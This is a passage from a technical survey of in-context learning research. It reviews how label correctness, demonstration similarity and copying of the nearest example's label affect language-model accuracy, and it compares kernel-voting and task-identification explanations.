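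Small models released since then are more affected by wrong labels than the small models of 2023. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 69.5% over eight tasks with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight that had systematically wrong labels. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with wrong ones. The wrong labels clearly affected the model, but it was not applying the reversed rule, which would have brought accuracy below 10%. Wrong labels did far less harm on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same. Accuracy there was 40.6% with no demonstrations, 78.4% with correct labels and 71.6% with wrong ones, so demonstrations with wrong labels still gave 82% of the gain. How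 much correct labels matter therefore depends on the task, even for a single model.

Other recent work disagrees about how easily a model learns a reversed rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion weights could learn a reversed rule from context. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that in-context learning alone performed poorly on a navigation task with flipped answers. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the difference, since *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed many more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

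The idea that demonstrations show the set of possible answers has held up better. Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion weights, none of them trained to follow instructions. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the "dog" queries right. When the labels were five nonsense words, the models gave those words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. In a version with four animals, accuracy was 78 to 92% with a balanced set of correct labels, 45 to 73% with random ones, and zero when all the labels were the same wrong one. Random labels reduced accuracy more here than they did in 2022, perhaps partly because three in four of them are wrong when there are four classes. Liu warns that a selection method may accidentally return demonstrations that all have the same label.

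The value of checking demonstrations' labels depends on how many are wrong. At the average sensitivity to label correctness that Yoo and colleagues found, correcting a pool with 10% wrong labels would add about 3 points. Nearest-neighbour selection added about as much on SST-2 in Shu and Du's tests of Llama 3 8B, though this comparison is only rough because the models and datasets differ. Correctness can't explain that gain, because the nearest and random demonstrations came from the same pool and all had gold labels. Correctness matters more when selecting from noisy pools, such as the web text in which Vilar and colleagues found sentences paired with the wrong translation.

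### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the inputs of demonstrations but kept every answer correct. For SST-2, they reversed the sentiment and changed the label to match. For example, if "this film is wonderful" becomes "I can't say this film is wonderful", its label changes from positive to negative. They edited 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the 32 demonstrations in each prompt and averaged accuracy over 100 random runs. Every demonstration and the query came with an instruction to judge sentiment, and the models could answer only "positive" or "negative", so a drop in accuracy can't come from an unclear task or set of answers.

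In one further test, they replaced the inputs of the demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". In another, they gave the queries the same kind of edit as the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy for 8 of the 15 models when all 32 demonstrations are of the kind named.

| Model | Ordinary queries: zero-shot | Original demos | Neutral facts | Edited demos | Edited queries: zero-shot | Original demos | Edited demos |
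|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 85.6 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 95.1 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 83.2 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
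| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

On ordinary queries, 7 of the 15 models scored more than five points lower with edited demonstrations than with none. The models were nearly perfect without demonstrations, so this experiment measures harm and provides little evidence about where gains come from. Most of the damage occurred only when the prompt contained few or no ordinary reviews. Llama-3.1 8B still scored 96.6% when half the demonstrations were edited and 90.9% when three quarters were. The largest of the recent Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models lost less than a point. The experiment did not include the strongest models of 2026.

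The effect was weaker on logic problems, where Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises without changing the reasoning or the answer. On the hardest set, Qwen2.5 14B scored 56.5% with no demonstrations, 74.5% with eight original ones and 67.6% with eight edited ones, so it kept about 60% of the gain. In arithmetic word problems with irrelevant numbers added, the result depended on the model. Llama-2 7B fell from 50.5% to 28.2% on the harder set, while the 13B version stayed at 56%.

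### Likeness to the query or to its kind

Qiu and colleagues explain the harm as a mismatch between the demonstrations as a group and the queries as a group. A model uses the whole prompt to work out which features of an input decide the answer, and a prompt full of negated praise suggests that praise should count as negative. The results on the edited queries partly support this explanation. On those queries, 11 of the 15 models did better with edited demonstrations than with original ones, even though nobody had matched the demonstrations to individual queries. But 6 of the 15 still did worse with edited demonstrations than with none, so matching the two groups doesn't guarantee a gain.

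The results for neutral facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that input similarity is what matters. A sentence about the sun is much less similar to a film review than an edited film review is, yet it did little or no harm for most models. The edited sentences were very close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, and BM25 picked almost the same eight best matches for a query from either set. When Qiu and colleagues used edits that changed the wording more, the edits did less harm at low shares of edited demonstrations.

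A narrower explanation fits better, which is that demonstrations help when they suggest a link between wording and label that also holds for the query. Neutral facts suggest no such link, because any sentiment label on them is arbitrary. An edited review links "wonderful" to "negative", and a model that gives too little weight to "can't" may treat it much like a review with a flipped label. This would explain why Llama-2 7B did badly on ordinary queries and fairly well on edited ones. It does not explain why the two 2B models got even worse on edited queries when the demonstrations had the same kind of edit.

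Min and colleagues found a much larger drop in performance when they replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, but their prompts usually had no instruction, so the inputs had to help show what the task was. When the instruction is clear, the kind of input may matter mainly because of the rule it suggests. Neither experiment can separate the effect of similarity to one query from that of similarity to a whole group of queries, because neither used ordinary demonstrations chosen for each query. Separating the two would require comparing the nearest edited demonstrations with random edited ones on the edited queries.

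## Does a similar demonstration help by passing on its label?

Most experiments with wrong labels used random demonstrations, which are rarely very similar to the query. Nearest neighbours are very similar to it, and similar texts often have the same label. If 85% of the queries in a dataset shared a label with their nearest neighbour in the pool, a model that always repeated the neighbour's label would score 85% without learning anything about the task.

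*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this behaviour and called it the copying effect. When one demonstration's input is very similar to the query, the model strongly tends to answer with that demonstration's label. If copying explains the selection gain, close neighbours should help when their labels are right and do harm when they are wrong. The model should also be no more accurate than the labels it copies.

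### A wrong label on a close match

Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-J with the channel method on three sets of customer reviews (CR, Amazon and Yelp), using random demonstrations or nearest neighbours, each with gold labels and with random ones. With random demonstrations, the labels hardly mattered, as Min and colleagues had found. In the paper's main results for this model and method, 16 random demonstrations scored 84.4% on CR with gold labels and 82.3% with random ones, and the scores on Amazon and Yelp differed by less than half a point. Nearest neighbours scored significantly lower with random labels than with gold ones.

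In a more extreme test on CR, one demonstration was identical to the query. When it had the right label, GPT-J gave that label 90.8% of the time and GPT-NeoX 94.2%. When it had the wrong label, they gave the wrong label 73.9% and 81.7% of the time. CR has only two labels, so GPT-J's accuracy with the wrong label was 26.1%, compared with 84.4% with ordinary random demonstrations. The right label raised its accuracy by only about 6 points. If the same reviews appeared in both conditions, GPT-J gave the demonstration's label both times for at least 64.7% of them (90.8 + 73.9 − 100).

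These figures are probably an upper limit for ordinary use, because a demonstration pool rarely contains the query itself. The channel method may also exaggerate the effect. It puts the label before the text, so a review that has already appeared after "terrible" may become more probable after that label simply because the model repeats the passage.

Even so, the result limits the earlier finding that correct labels hardly matter, because someone who retrieves close neighbours can't safely ignore wrong labels in the pool. In *SELF-ICL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) raised the same concern about demonstrations that a model writes for itself. They asked an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to invent three questions modelled on the query and answer them, then used these as demonstrations. Average accuracy on 23 difficult reasoning tasks rose from 50.8 to 53.9%. When they removed the words "new",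 "diverse" and "creative" from the instruction, the invented questions were more similar to the query and accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model copied the demonstrations' answers, which is plausible because many of those answers must have been wrong. But the questions were also less varied, which could have lowered accuracy too.

### Similar text with random labels

*Z-ICL* is mainly a method for building demonstrations without labelled data. It searches a large collection of raw text for sentences similar to the query and gives each a random label. To weaken copying, it then replaces each retrieved sentence with the one next to it in the original document, and replaces the label words with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". The model still has to choose between the original labels. The table gives average accuracy on six datasets whose subject areas the collection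 covers, with random labels in all demonstrations.

| Model and method | No demonstrations | Random sentences | Nearest sentences | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, channel | 61.0 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT-J, direct | 54.8 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, channel | 43.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, direct | 42.8 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 65.4 |

Nearest sentences beat random ones in three of the four rows. They were no more likely to have correct labels, so correct labels can't explain the difference. Similarity therefore seems to help apart from the labels, though perhaps only because it finds the right kind of text. The collection includes contracts and scientific papers as well as reviews, so a random sentence may have nothing to do with the task. On three sets of film reviews that the collection didn't cover, nearest sentences did worse than random ones in three of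 the four settings.

The two changes raised the scores for nearest sentences by 1.7 to 7.4 points, which suggests that copying had been lowering those scores. In further tests, even unrelated random words worked better as labels than the original label words, presumably because the model could not repeat them as its answer. Synonyms worked best, and helped most when the demonstrations were the nearest sentences.

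### Scoring the neighbours without a language model

Using the neighbours' labels as the answer, without a language model, shows how accurate copying alone would be. Liu and colleagues did this for IMDB film reviews by retrieving the three nearest SST-2 sentences for each review and taking the majority label. They then compared the accuracy with GPT-3's when given the same three sentences as demonstrations.

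| Encoder | Majority vote of neighbours | GPT-3 with the same neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa as released | 50.20 | 91.99 |
| RoBERTa trained on SST-2 sentiment labels | 92.46 | 93.43 |

With the general encoder, the neighbours' labels predicted the query's label no better than chance, so GPT-3 could not have reached 91.99% by repeating the majority label. If the gain of about 4 points over random demonstrations is real, it must come from something other than matching labels. One possibility is that the encoder returned many of the same sentences for different reviews, because whole reviews and single sentences are so unlike each other. Those sentences may have been good demonstrations in general.

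With the sentiment encoder, however, the neighbours' labels alone score 92.46%, less than a point below GPT-3. Between the first row and the second, the labels became 42 points more accurate but GPT-3 gained only 1.4 points, so the close scores in the second row are weak evidence of copying. With 25,000 test reviews, the 1.4-point gain is too large to be sampling error, so better labels may have helped a little. GPT-3 could already judge sentiment well and had little to gain from them, which makes IMDB a poor test of whether copying helps.

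Copying whole outputs also does not explain gains on tasks where every output is different. On ToTTo, the table-description task, using the nearest example's sentence as the answer scored much worse than GPT-3 did with random demonstrations.

Copying can help more when there are many labels. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) tested three datasets of user requests, with 64 to 150 possible intents, and GoEmotions, which has more than 25 emotions. A version of SBERT retrieved demonstrations from a pool of 5 or 10 examples per class. For the larger pool, the table compares LLaMA 2 with a rule that always gives the label of the nearest example. The first three rows show accuracy with 20 demonstrations. The last shows F1 averaged over the classes, excluding "neutral", with as many demonstrations as would fit into 2,000 tokens.

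| Dataset | Nearest example's label | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 85.39 | 89.45 | 90.58 |
| HWU64 | 75.46 | 87.82 | 89.77 |
| CLINC150 | 84.84 | 95.20 | 97.13 |
| GoEmotions | 11.02 | 31.40 | 37.81 |

On BANKING77, copying the nearest demonstration's label scores within about 5 points of the larger model and almost exactly matches OPT 13B, an older Meta model that scored 85.65. On HWU64, however, LLaMA 2 7B beat copying by 12 points, so it must have used more than the nearest label. It could still have copied from another of the 20 demonstrations, since one of them may well have the right label even when the nearest does not.

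Milios and colleagues also trained the encoder to place examples of the same class close together. If the language models had mostly repeated the nearest example's label, their scores should have risen by about as much as that label's accuracy. On HWU64, the nearest label became 7.6 points more accurate, but LLaMA 7B gained only 0.4 points and LLaMA 65B less than 0.1. On BANKING77, the nearest label improved by 2.0 points while LLaMA 65B lost 1.8. The CLINC150 results fit copying somewhat better, with gains of 6.6 points for the nearest label and 2.4 for LLaMA 7B.

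### Changing the examples but keeping the labels

Milios and colleagues then changed one feature of the retrieved demonstrations at a time. They tested models including LLaMA 7B and OPT 175B, which is about the size of GPT-3.

| Change | What stayed the same | Effect on HWU64 | Effect on GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names became "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on | The inputs and which ones belonged together | All models lost accuracy, but more demonstrations still helped | A large loss |
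| Other examples from the same classes replaced the retrieved ones | The labels, how often each appeared, and their correctness | Both models lost accuracy; OPT 175B lost more as demonstrations were added, while LLaMA 7B's loss stayed roughly constant | Almost none |
| The labels were shuffled among the examples | The inputs and how often each label appeared | The largest loss, which grew with the number of demonstrations and was greater for the larger model | A loss, again greater for the larger model |

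The test that replaced the examples is the most informative, because it reduced similarity without changing the labels. If the models had only chosen the most common label, or used the demonstrations as a shortlist of likely classes, the replacement would not have lowered accuracy. It did lower accuracy on HWU64, so similarity contributes something there beyond putting the right labels in the prompt. The test may understate this contribution, because the new examples had the same intents as the old ones and were probably still fairly similar to the query.

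But this doesn't rule out copying. A prompt for HWU64 contains several classes, and a model that copies has to find the closest example to know which label to repeat. After the replacement, the closest example may belong to the wrong class. The GoEmotions result also fits copying. The closest example there seldom has the right label, so a model would gain little by copying it, and replacing it did almost no harm.

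OPT 13B scored 85.65 on BANKING77 when the most similar demonstration came last, directly before the query, but 73.64 when it came first. For LLaMA 65B, the difference was less than 3 points. The effect of order could come from copying the most similar demonstration's label or from recency bias, a tendency to predict labels near the end of the prompt. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists recency bias and majority-label bias, a tendency to predict the most frequent label, as reasons why in-context learning is unstable. Either bias could make a model repeat a label regardless of how similar its demonstration is to the query.

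### Nearest neighbours from the right and the wrong class

Long and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the label from the effect of similarity. Nearest neighbours raised overall accuracy over random demonstrations by 2.7 points for both ChatGPT and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 6.5 for Mistral 7B and 1.3 for Llama 2 13B. Discrimination, the net share of valid answers corrected, rose by 3.2, 3.7, 3.9 and 0.5 points respectively. Discrimination therefore accounts for all of the improvement on the two OpenAI models, more than half on Mistral and less than half on Llama 2.

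Long and colleagues tested whether the models were following the neighbours' labels by using each query's gold label to restrict the pool of demonstrations. In one pair of conditions, all five demonstrations came from the query's own class, and in another they all came from other classes. Each pair had one condition with random demonstrations and one with the nearest available. The table gives the average discrimination score, in percentage points, over nine datasets (seven for Llama 2).

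| Demonstrations | ChatGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class, random | 0.91 | 0.42 | −1.82 | 0.12 |
| Any class, nearest | 4.15 | 4.10 | 2.08 | 0.64 |
| Right class, random | −0.46 | −1.36 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| Right class, nearest | 4.90 | 2.61 | 7.03 | 5.68 |
| Wrong class, random | 1.03 | 3.62 | −3.68 | −11.12 |
| Wrong class, nearest | −5.30 | −1.58 | −9.77 | −16.50 |

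The nearest demonstrations beat random ones by 4.0 to 5.6 points when the class is right, but do worse than random ones by 5.2 to 6.3 points when it is wrong. If similar text helped mainly by showing the subject or style of the query, it should have helped, or at least done no harm, even with the wrong class. The right label isn't enough by itself either, since random demonstrations from the right class did slightly worse than ordinary random ones on both OpenAI models. On these tasks, similar demonstrations seem to work mostly by making a model more likely to follow their label.

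Majority-label bias can't explain this pattern on the two-class datasets, because all five wrong-class demonstrations have the same label whether they are random or nearest. On datasets with more classes, the bias could contribute, because the nearest wrong examples may cluster in one class. For ChatGPT, nearly nine-tenths of the average drop from random to nearest wrong-class demonstrations came from AG News, which sorts news stories by topic, and WNLI, which has 71 test items. Mistral's drop appeared on eight of the nine datasets.

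When every demonstration came from the right class, the models gave more answers outside the permitted set, probably because the prompt no longer showed the alternatives. As a result, ChatGPT's overall gain over zero-shot was smaller with the nearest right-class examples (17.4 points) than with ordinary nearest neighbours (22.0). Mistral and Llama 2 still did better overall with the right-class examples, because better discrimination outweighed the increase in invalid answers.

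### When the nearest answer is wrong

Copying should do the most harm when similar questions have different answers. For example, two questions may both ask which dataset a research paper used, but the answer depends on the paper. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of task in *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models*, using ChunkLlama2, a version of Llama 2 adapted to read longer texts. They tested it on Qasper (questions about research papers), QuALITY (multiple-choice questions about long documents) and QMSum (meeting summaries). They used BM25 to find the closest and farthest examples, with two demonstrations for each question-answering dataset and one for QMSum.

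| Model and dataset | Closest | Random | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Qasper | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| 7B, QuALITY | 33.9 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| 7B, QMSum | 15.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 13B, Qasper | 28.5 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| 13B, QuALITY | 46.2 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| 13B, QMSum | 15.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |

The closest examples did worse than random ones in all four question-answering comparisons, but only by 0.8 to 1.7 points. An and colleagues give no error margins, so each gap could be due to chance, though the consistent direction is somewhat reassuring. They suggest that the model copied the answer from the similar example, but they didn't test this by counting how often it happened. The results are stronger evidence that similarity didn't help than that copying did harm.

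How much a model copies also depends on its training. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on prompts that contained demonstrations, for tasks including translation and writing SQL queries. After training with random demonstrations, the models gained little when the prompt contained a close match to the query. After training with similar ones, they used close matches well but did poorly on translation when none was available. They also became somewhat more likely to copy irrelevant outputs. Training with a mixture of random and similar demonstrations largely avoided both problems.

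Malu and colleagues defined copying differently from Lyu and colleagues. They put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt with the wrong output. If the model reproduced that output, they treated this as proper in-context learning, because the model had followed the most relevant example. They counted it as blind copying only if the output came from one of the other demonstrations. By this standard, the behaviour that Lyu and colleagues measured with identical reviews is a reasonable way to use labelled examples rather than a failure to learn, although it leads to errors when the closest label is wrong.

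Whether a model can do more than follow the closest example is a separate question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, devised a task in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. The prompt defines word endings, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It shows that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um" and then asks for many big "wugs". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example would write "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers:

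P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

Of the 17 open models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had one of at most 0.30, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the difference. Pythia-12B, from 2023, favoured the copied answer, while the newer and smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B favoured the correct one. Removing the closest example made the copied answer less likely, but removing unrelated lines had little effect.

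Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training. Early on, the closest example's ending influenced the answer more than the word in the question that called for a different ending. That word became the stronger influence between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion. The copying that Lyu and colleagues found in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX may therefore be weaker in models with more or better training. However, this evidence comes from made-up words, and the 17 models did not include the strongest models of 2026.

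## Do models look up similar demonstrations internally?

To repeat the label of the closest demonstration, as GPT-J often did with customer reviews, a model first has to find that demonstration. Nearly all the language models discussed so far are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, and they could find it using attention, the operation that lets a layer collect information from earlier words. Attention gives each earlier word a weight and adds up the information stored at those words in proportion to the weights. If the weights rise with similarity to the query, and the stored information is the label, attention works as a vote in which similar demonstrations count for more.

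### A vote weighted by similarity

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. At the position where the model has to answer, a head computes a vector q. For each earlier position i it computes a key kᵢ, which it compares with q, and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. Its output is

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. To turn this into a vote, suppose that q represents the query's input x, and that the head attends only to the label of each demonstration. Suppose also that the key at that position represents the demonstration's input xᵢ and the value represents its label yᵢ. Finally, let q · kᵢ equal β × s(x, xᵢ), where s is a similarity score and β is a positive number. Substituting these gives

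ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ exp(β s(x, xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β s(x, xⱼ))

The prediction ŷ is an average of the demonstrations' labels, weighted by exp(β × similarity). Statisticians call this method kernel smoothing or kernel regression, and the kernel is the function that turns similarity into weight. If all the vectors have length 1 and s is their cosine similarity, then ‖x − xᵢ‖² = 2 − 2s(x, xᵢ), so the weights are proportional to exp(−β‖x − xᵢ‖²/2). This is a bell curve centred on the query, and a larger β makes it narrower.

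Take a prompt with three demonstrations:

| Similarity to query | Label | Weight at β = 10 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.5 | negative | 1.8% | 29.4% |
| 0.4 | negative | 0.7% | 26.6% |

With the same similarities and labels, the positive label gets about 98% of the weight at β = 10 but about 44% at β = 1, so the answer changes from positive to negative. The change happens at a β of about 1.55. When β is zero, the formula gives a plain majority vote, and as β grows without limit, it gives the label of the nearest demonstration.

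If models work this way, nearest-neighbour selection could help by adding a closer demonstration to the prompt or by removing distant ones that would otherwise influence the answer. Removing distant ones matters only when β is small. In the example, dropping the two negative demonstrations would reverse the answer at β = 1 but leave it unchanged at β = 10.

### What the proofs cover

A single attention layer can learn to use a large β. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives labelled points spread evenly over a sphere, with labels of +1 or −1 that are unrelated to position. The layer is trained to output the label of the point nearest to a new one. The paper proves that, with a suitable initialization and enough examples, training brings the error down to zero. The trained layer also behaves like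 a nearest-neighbour rule on other data on the sphere, provided that the nearest point is closer by some margin than any point with a different label. Because the layer was trained specifically to output the nearest label, the proof doesn't show that a model trained to predict text will learn the same lookup.

Taking a majority vote among several neighbours is harder. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that no single attention layer can do this in one step for every prompt when the number of neighbours is odd and at least three, even if the demonstrations' distances to the query are clearly different. A majority vote needs equal weights for the chosen neighbours and none for the rest, but attention's exponential weights fall off smoothly with distance. Lowering β to even out the neighbours' weights also gives weight to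 distant demonstrations, while raising it to exclude them leaves almost all the weight on the closest one. A single layer can take the vote if it writes intermediate steps, each picking the nearest demonstration not yet used. Full-size models have dozens of layers, so this limit may not apply to them.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tried to derive the vote from ordinary language-model training. They assumed that the training text comes from a set of hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and produce a word at each step. They also assumed that each task has its own starting state, that tasks are distinguishable, and that a special token separates the demonstrations. Under these assumptions, as the number of demonstrations n grows, the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner approach those of a kernel regression.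 Part of the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The rest doesn't shrink, and is larger the more the task's text differs from the training text.

This theorem gives only limited support to the idea of an internal vote. Its kernel is a dot product rather than the exponential used in attention, so Han and colleagues call the match a loose analogy. The proof shows that Bayesian inference and kernel regression both approach the correct label probabilities. Two sound methods will agree given enough data, so their agreement doesn't show which one a model uses, especially with only eight demonstrations.

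Tang, Peng and Huang (2025), in *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning*, derived a similarity measure from an error bound. They analysed a small predictor that sits on top of a language model's embeddings and estimates from the demonstrations how those embeddings relate to the labels. In simplified notation, if the embeddings capture everything relevant to the task, then

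expected squared error ≤ (d / n) × m × u

where d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, n is the number of demonstrations, m is the mismatch between the query and the demonstrations, and u is how uncertain the labels are once the inputs are known. The mismatch is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the query's embeddings have the same structure as the average demonstration's. The proposed similarity measure is 1/m. Unlike cosine similarity between two texts, it compares the query with the whole set of demonstrations. The bound also implies that similarity matters less when the input nearly determines the label, because u is then close to zero.

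This form of the bound holds only when the demonstrations cover every direction in the embedding space. Eight demonstrations with two possible labels can cover at most 16 directions, far fewer than a typical embedding has. For such prompts, Tang and colleagues add a penalty for any part of the query's embedding that the demonstrations leave uncovered, which can be large even when u is zero. Their analysis also describes the added predictor, not the language model's own attention, so it can guide the choice of demonstrations but doesn't explain how a model uses them.

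### Recognizing a task instead

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalized the rival account, that demonstrations mostly show the model which familiar task to do. One of their prompts contains the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the start of a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". Neither demonstration contains that answer, so the model must have learned it in training. The demonstrations only show that the task is to give a nationality, rather than a profession or a date of birth.

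Xie and colleagues assume that each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which the model must infer to predict the text well. It makes the same inference about a prompt. For a finite set of tasks,

P(output | prompt) = Σ over tasks of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose two candidate tasks are equally likely at first, and each demonstration is four times as probable under the right one. After n independent demonstrations, the odds in favor of the right task are 4ⁿ to 1, so three demonstrations give odds of 64 to 1. The model's answer then depends almost entirely on what it knows about the right task. Unlike ordinary text, prompts join unrelated examples, and the joins add misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, if each demonstration provides more information about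 the task than the joins take away.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, which makes sense if inputs as well as labels help to identify the concept. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, also learned in context. With 64 demonstrations and a vocabulary of 50 words, an LSTM scored 95.8%, while the largest transformer scored 84.7%. In-context learning of this kind therefore doesn't require an attention lookup, although the artificial text may have suited LSTMs unusually well. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

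The two accounts lead to different predictions.

| Change to the prompt | Weighted vote | Task identification |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels on all demonstrations | Accuracy drops to chance | Small loss if the inputs and format still identify the task |
| Wrong label on one very similar demonstration | The answer becomes wrong if β is large | Little effect if the other demonstrations identify the task |
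| Correct demonstrations, all unlike the query | Nearly equal weights, so the most common label wins | Little loss if they clearly belong to the same task |
| A task absent from training | Can succeed if the similarity score suits the task | Fails |

The experiments with random labels favour task identification. Min and colleagues usually saw accuracy fall by no more than 5 points, whereas a vote among random labels in a two-class task would be right only half the time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't explain this result. But when a demonstration contained the same review as the query with the wrong label, GPT-J usually repeated that label, which favours the vote. Results for dissimilar demonstrations are mixed. Margatina and colleagues saw scores drop sharply with them, while GPT-4o-mini judged whether sentences were subjective about as well with dissimilar demonstrations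 as with random ones.

Neither account is therefore sufficient alone, but they may explain different parts of the gain. Task identification could account for most of the improvement from zero-shot accuracy to accuracy with random demonstrations, and the vote could account for the further improvement from using nearest neighbours. The Bayesian account can also explain some effects of wrong labels if it takes a lot of evidence to shift a model away from a familiar task. Earlier work developed this account in simplified settings, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* formalizes it for practical, large-scale ones.

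In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's reliance on similar demonstrations depends on recognizing the task. To measure recognition, they translated the model's internal state at a demonstration's label into words and checked how highly a word for the task ranked. For example, in a prompt about countries and their capitals, they looked for "capital" at the label "Berlin". By this measure, models recognized SST-2 and two simple tasks about capitals and the colours of objects, but not TREC, which sorts questions by type, or a task with emotion labels. Zhao and colleagues then added the query itself as a demonstration with a wrong label, and tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights.

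The effect of model size depended on the type of task. On recognized tasks, larger models tended to ignore the wrong label and use their own knowledge, while smaller ones tended to repeat it. On unrecognized tasks, larger models were more likely to repeat it, perhaps because they are better at finding the matching demonstration. This difference between task types would help explain why the evidence on size and copying is inconsistent. When the prompt for an unrecognized task contained nothing similar to the query, models often gave the label of the first demonstration, which neither account predicts.

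But the datasets also differ in their labels. TREC has six categories and the emotion data has four, with names such as "others" that are hard to guess from an example. Zhao and colleagues also decided which tasks counted as recognized using only Llama-2-7B and one short prompt per dataset. The reversal might therefore reflect how familiar or numerous the labels are rather than whether the model recognized the task.

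### Similar words or similar meaning

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested which kind of similarity a model follows. Each prompt contained a paraphrase of the query, a sentence that shared most of the query's words but had a different meaning, and a random example. For the query "The plot twists were unexpected and thrilling", the paraphrase was "The story developments were surprising and exciting", and the sentence with shared words was "The plot twists were predictable and dull". They labeled the three examples "s" (semantic), "l" (lexical) and "b" (baseline), respectively. These letters are unrelated to sentiment, so the model couldn't choose between them by their ordinary meaning.

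Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights. For each of four classification datasets, they used 20 sets of sentences written by GPT-4 and checked by hand. The prompts contained each example three times, because with one copy, models tended to treat the labels as a sequence and continue "a", "b", "c" with "d".

All the models chose the labels of the two similar sentences much more often than the random sentence's label. They chose the paraphrase's label somewhat more often than the label of the sentence with shared words, and this preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. This is some of the clearest evidence for the causal claim because each label appeared equally often and none was correct in the usual sense, so majority-label bias and knowledge of the task can't explain why the models avoided the random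 sentence's label.

The preference for meaning over shared words is less certain. The paraphrase always had the label "s", so a model biased towards that letter would show the same pattern. The experiment also used far closer matches than most demonstration pools contain, and it measured which label the models chose, not whether similar demonstrations made them more accurate. A model that chooses labels based on shared words can easily be wrong, since two reviews can differ only in whether they use "thrilling" or "dull".

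### Evidence from attention heads

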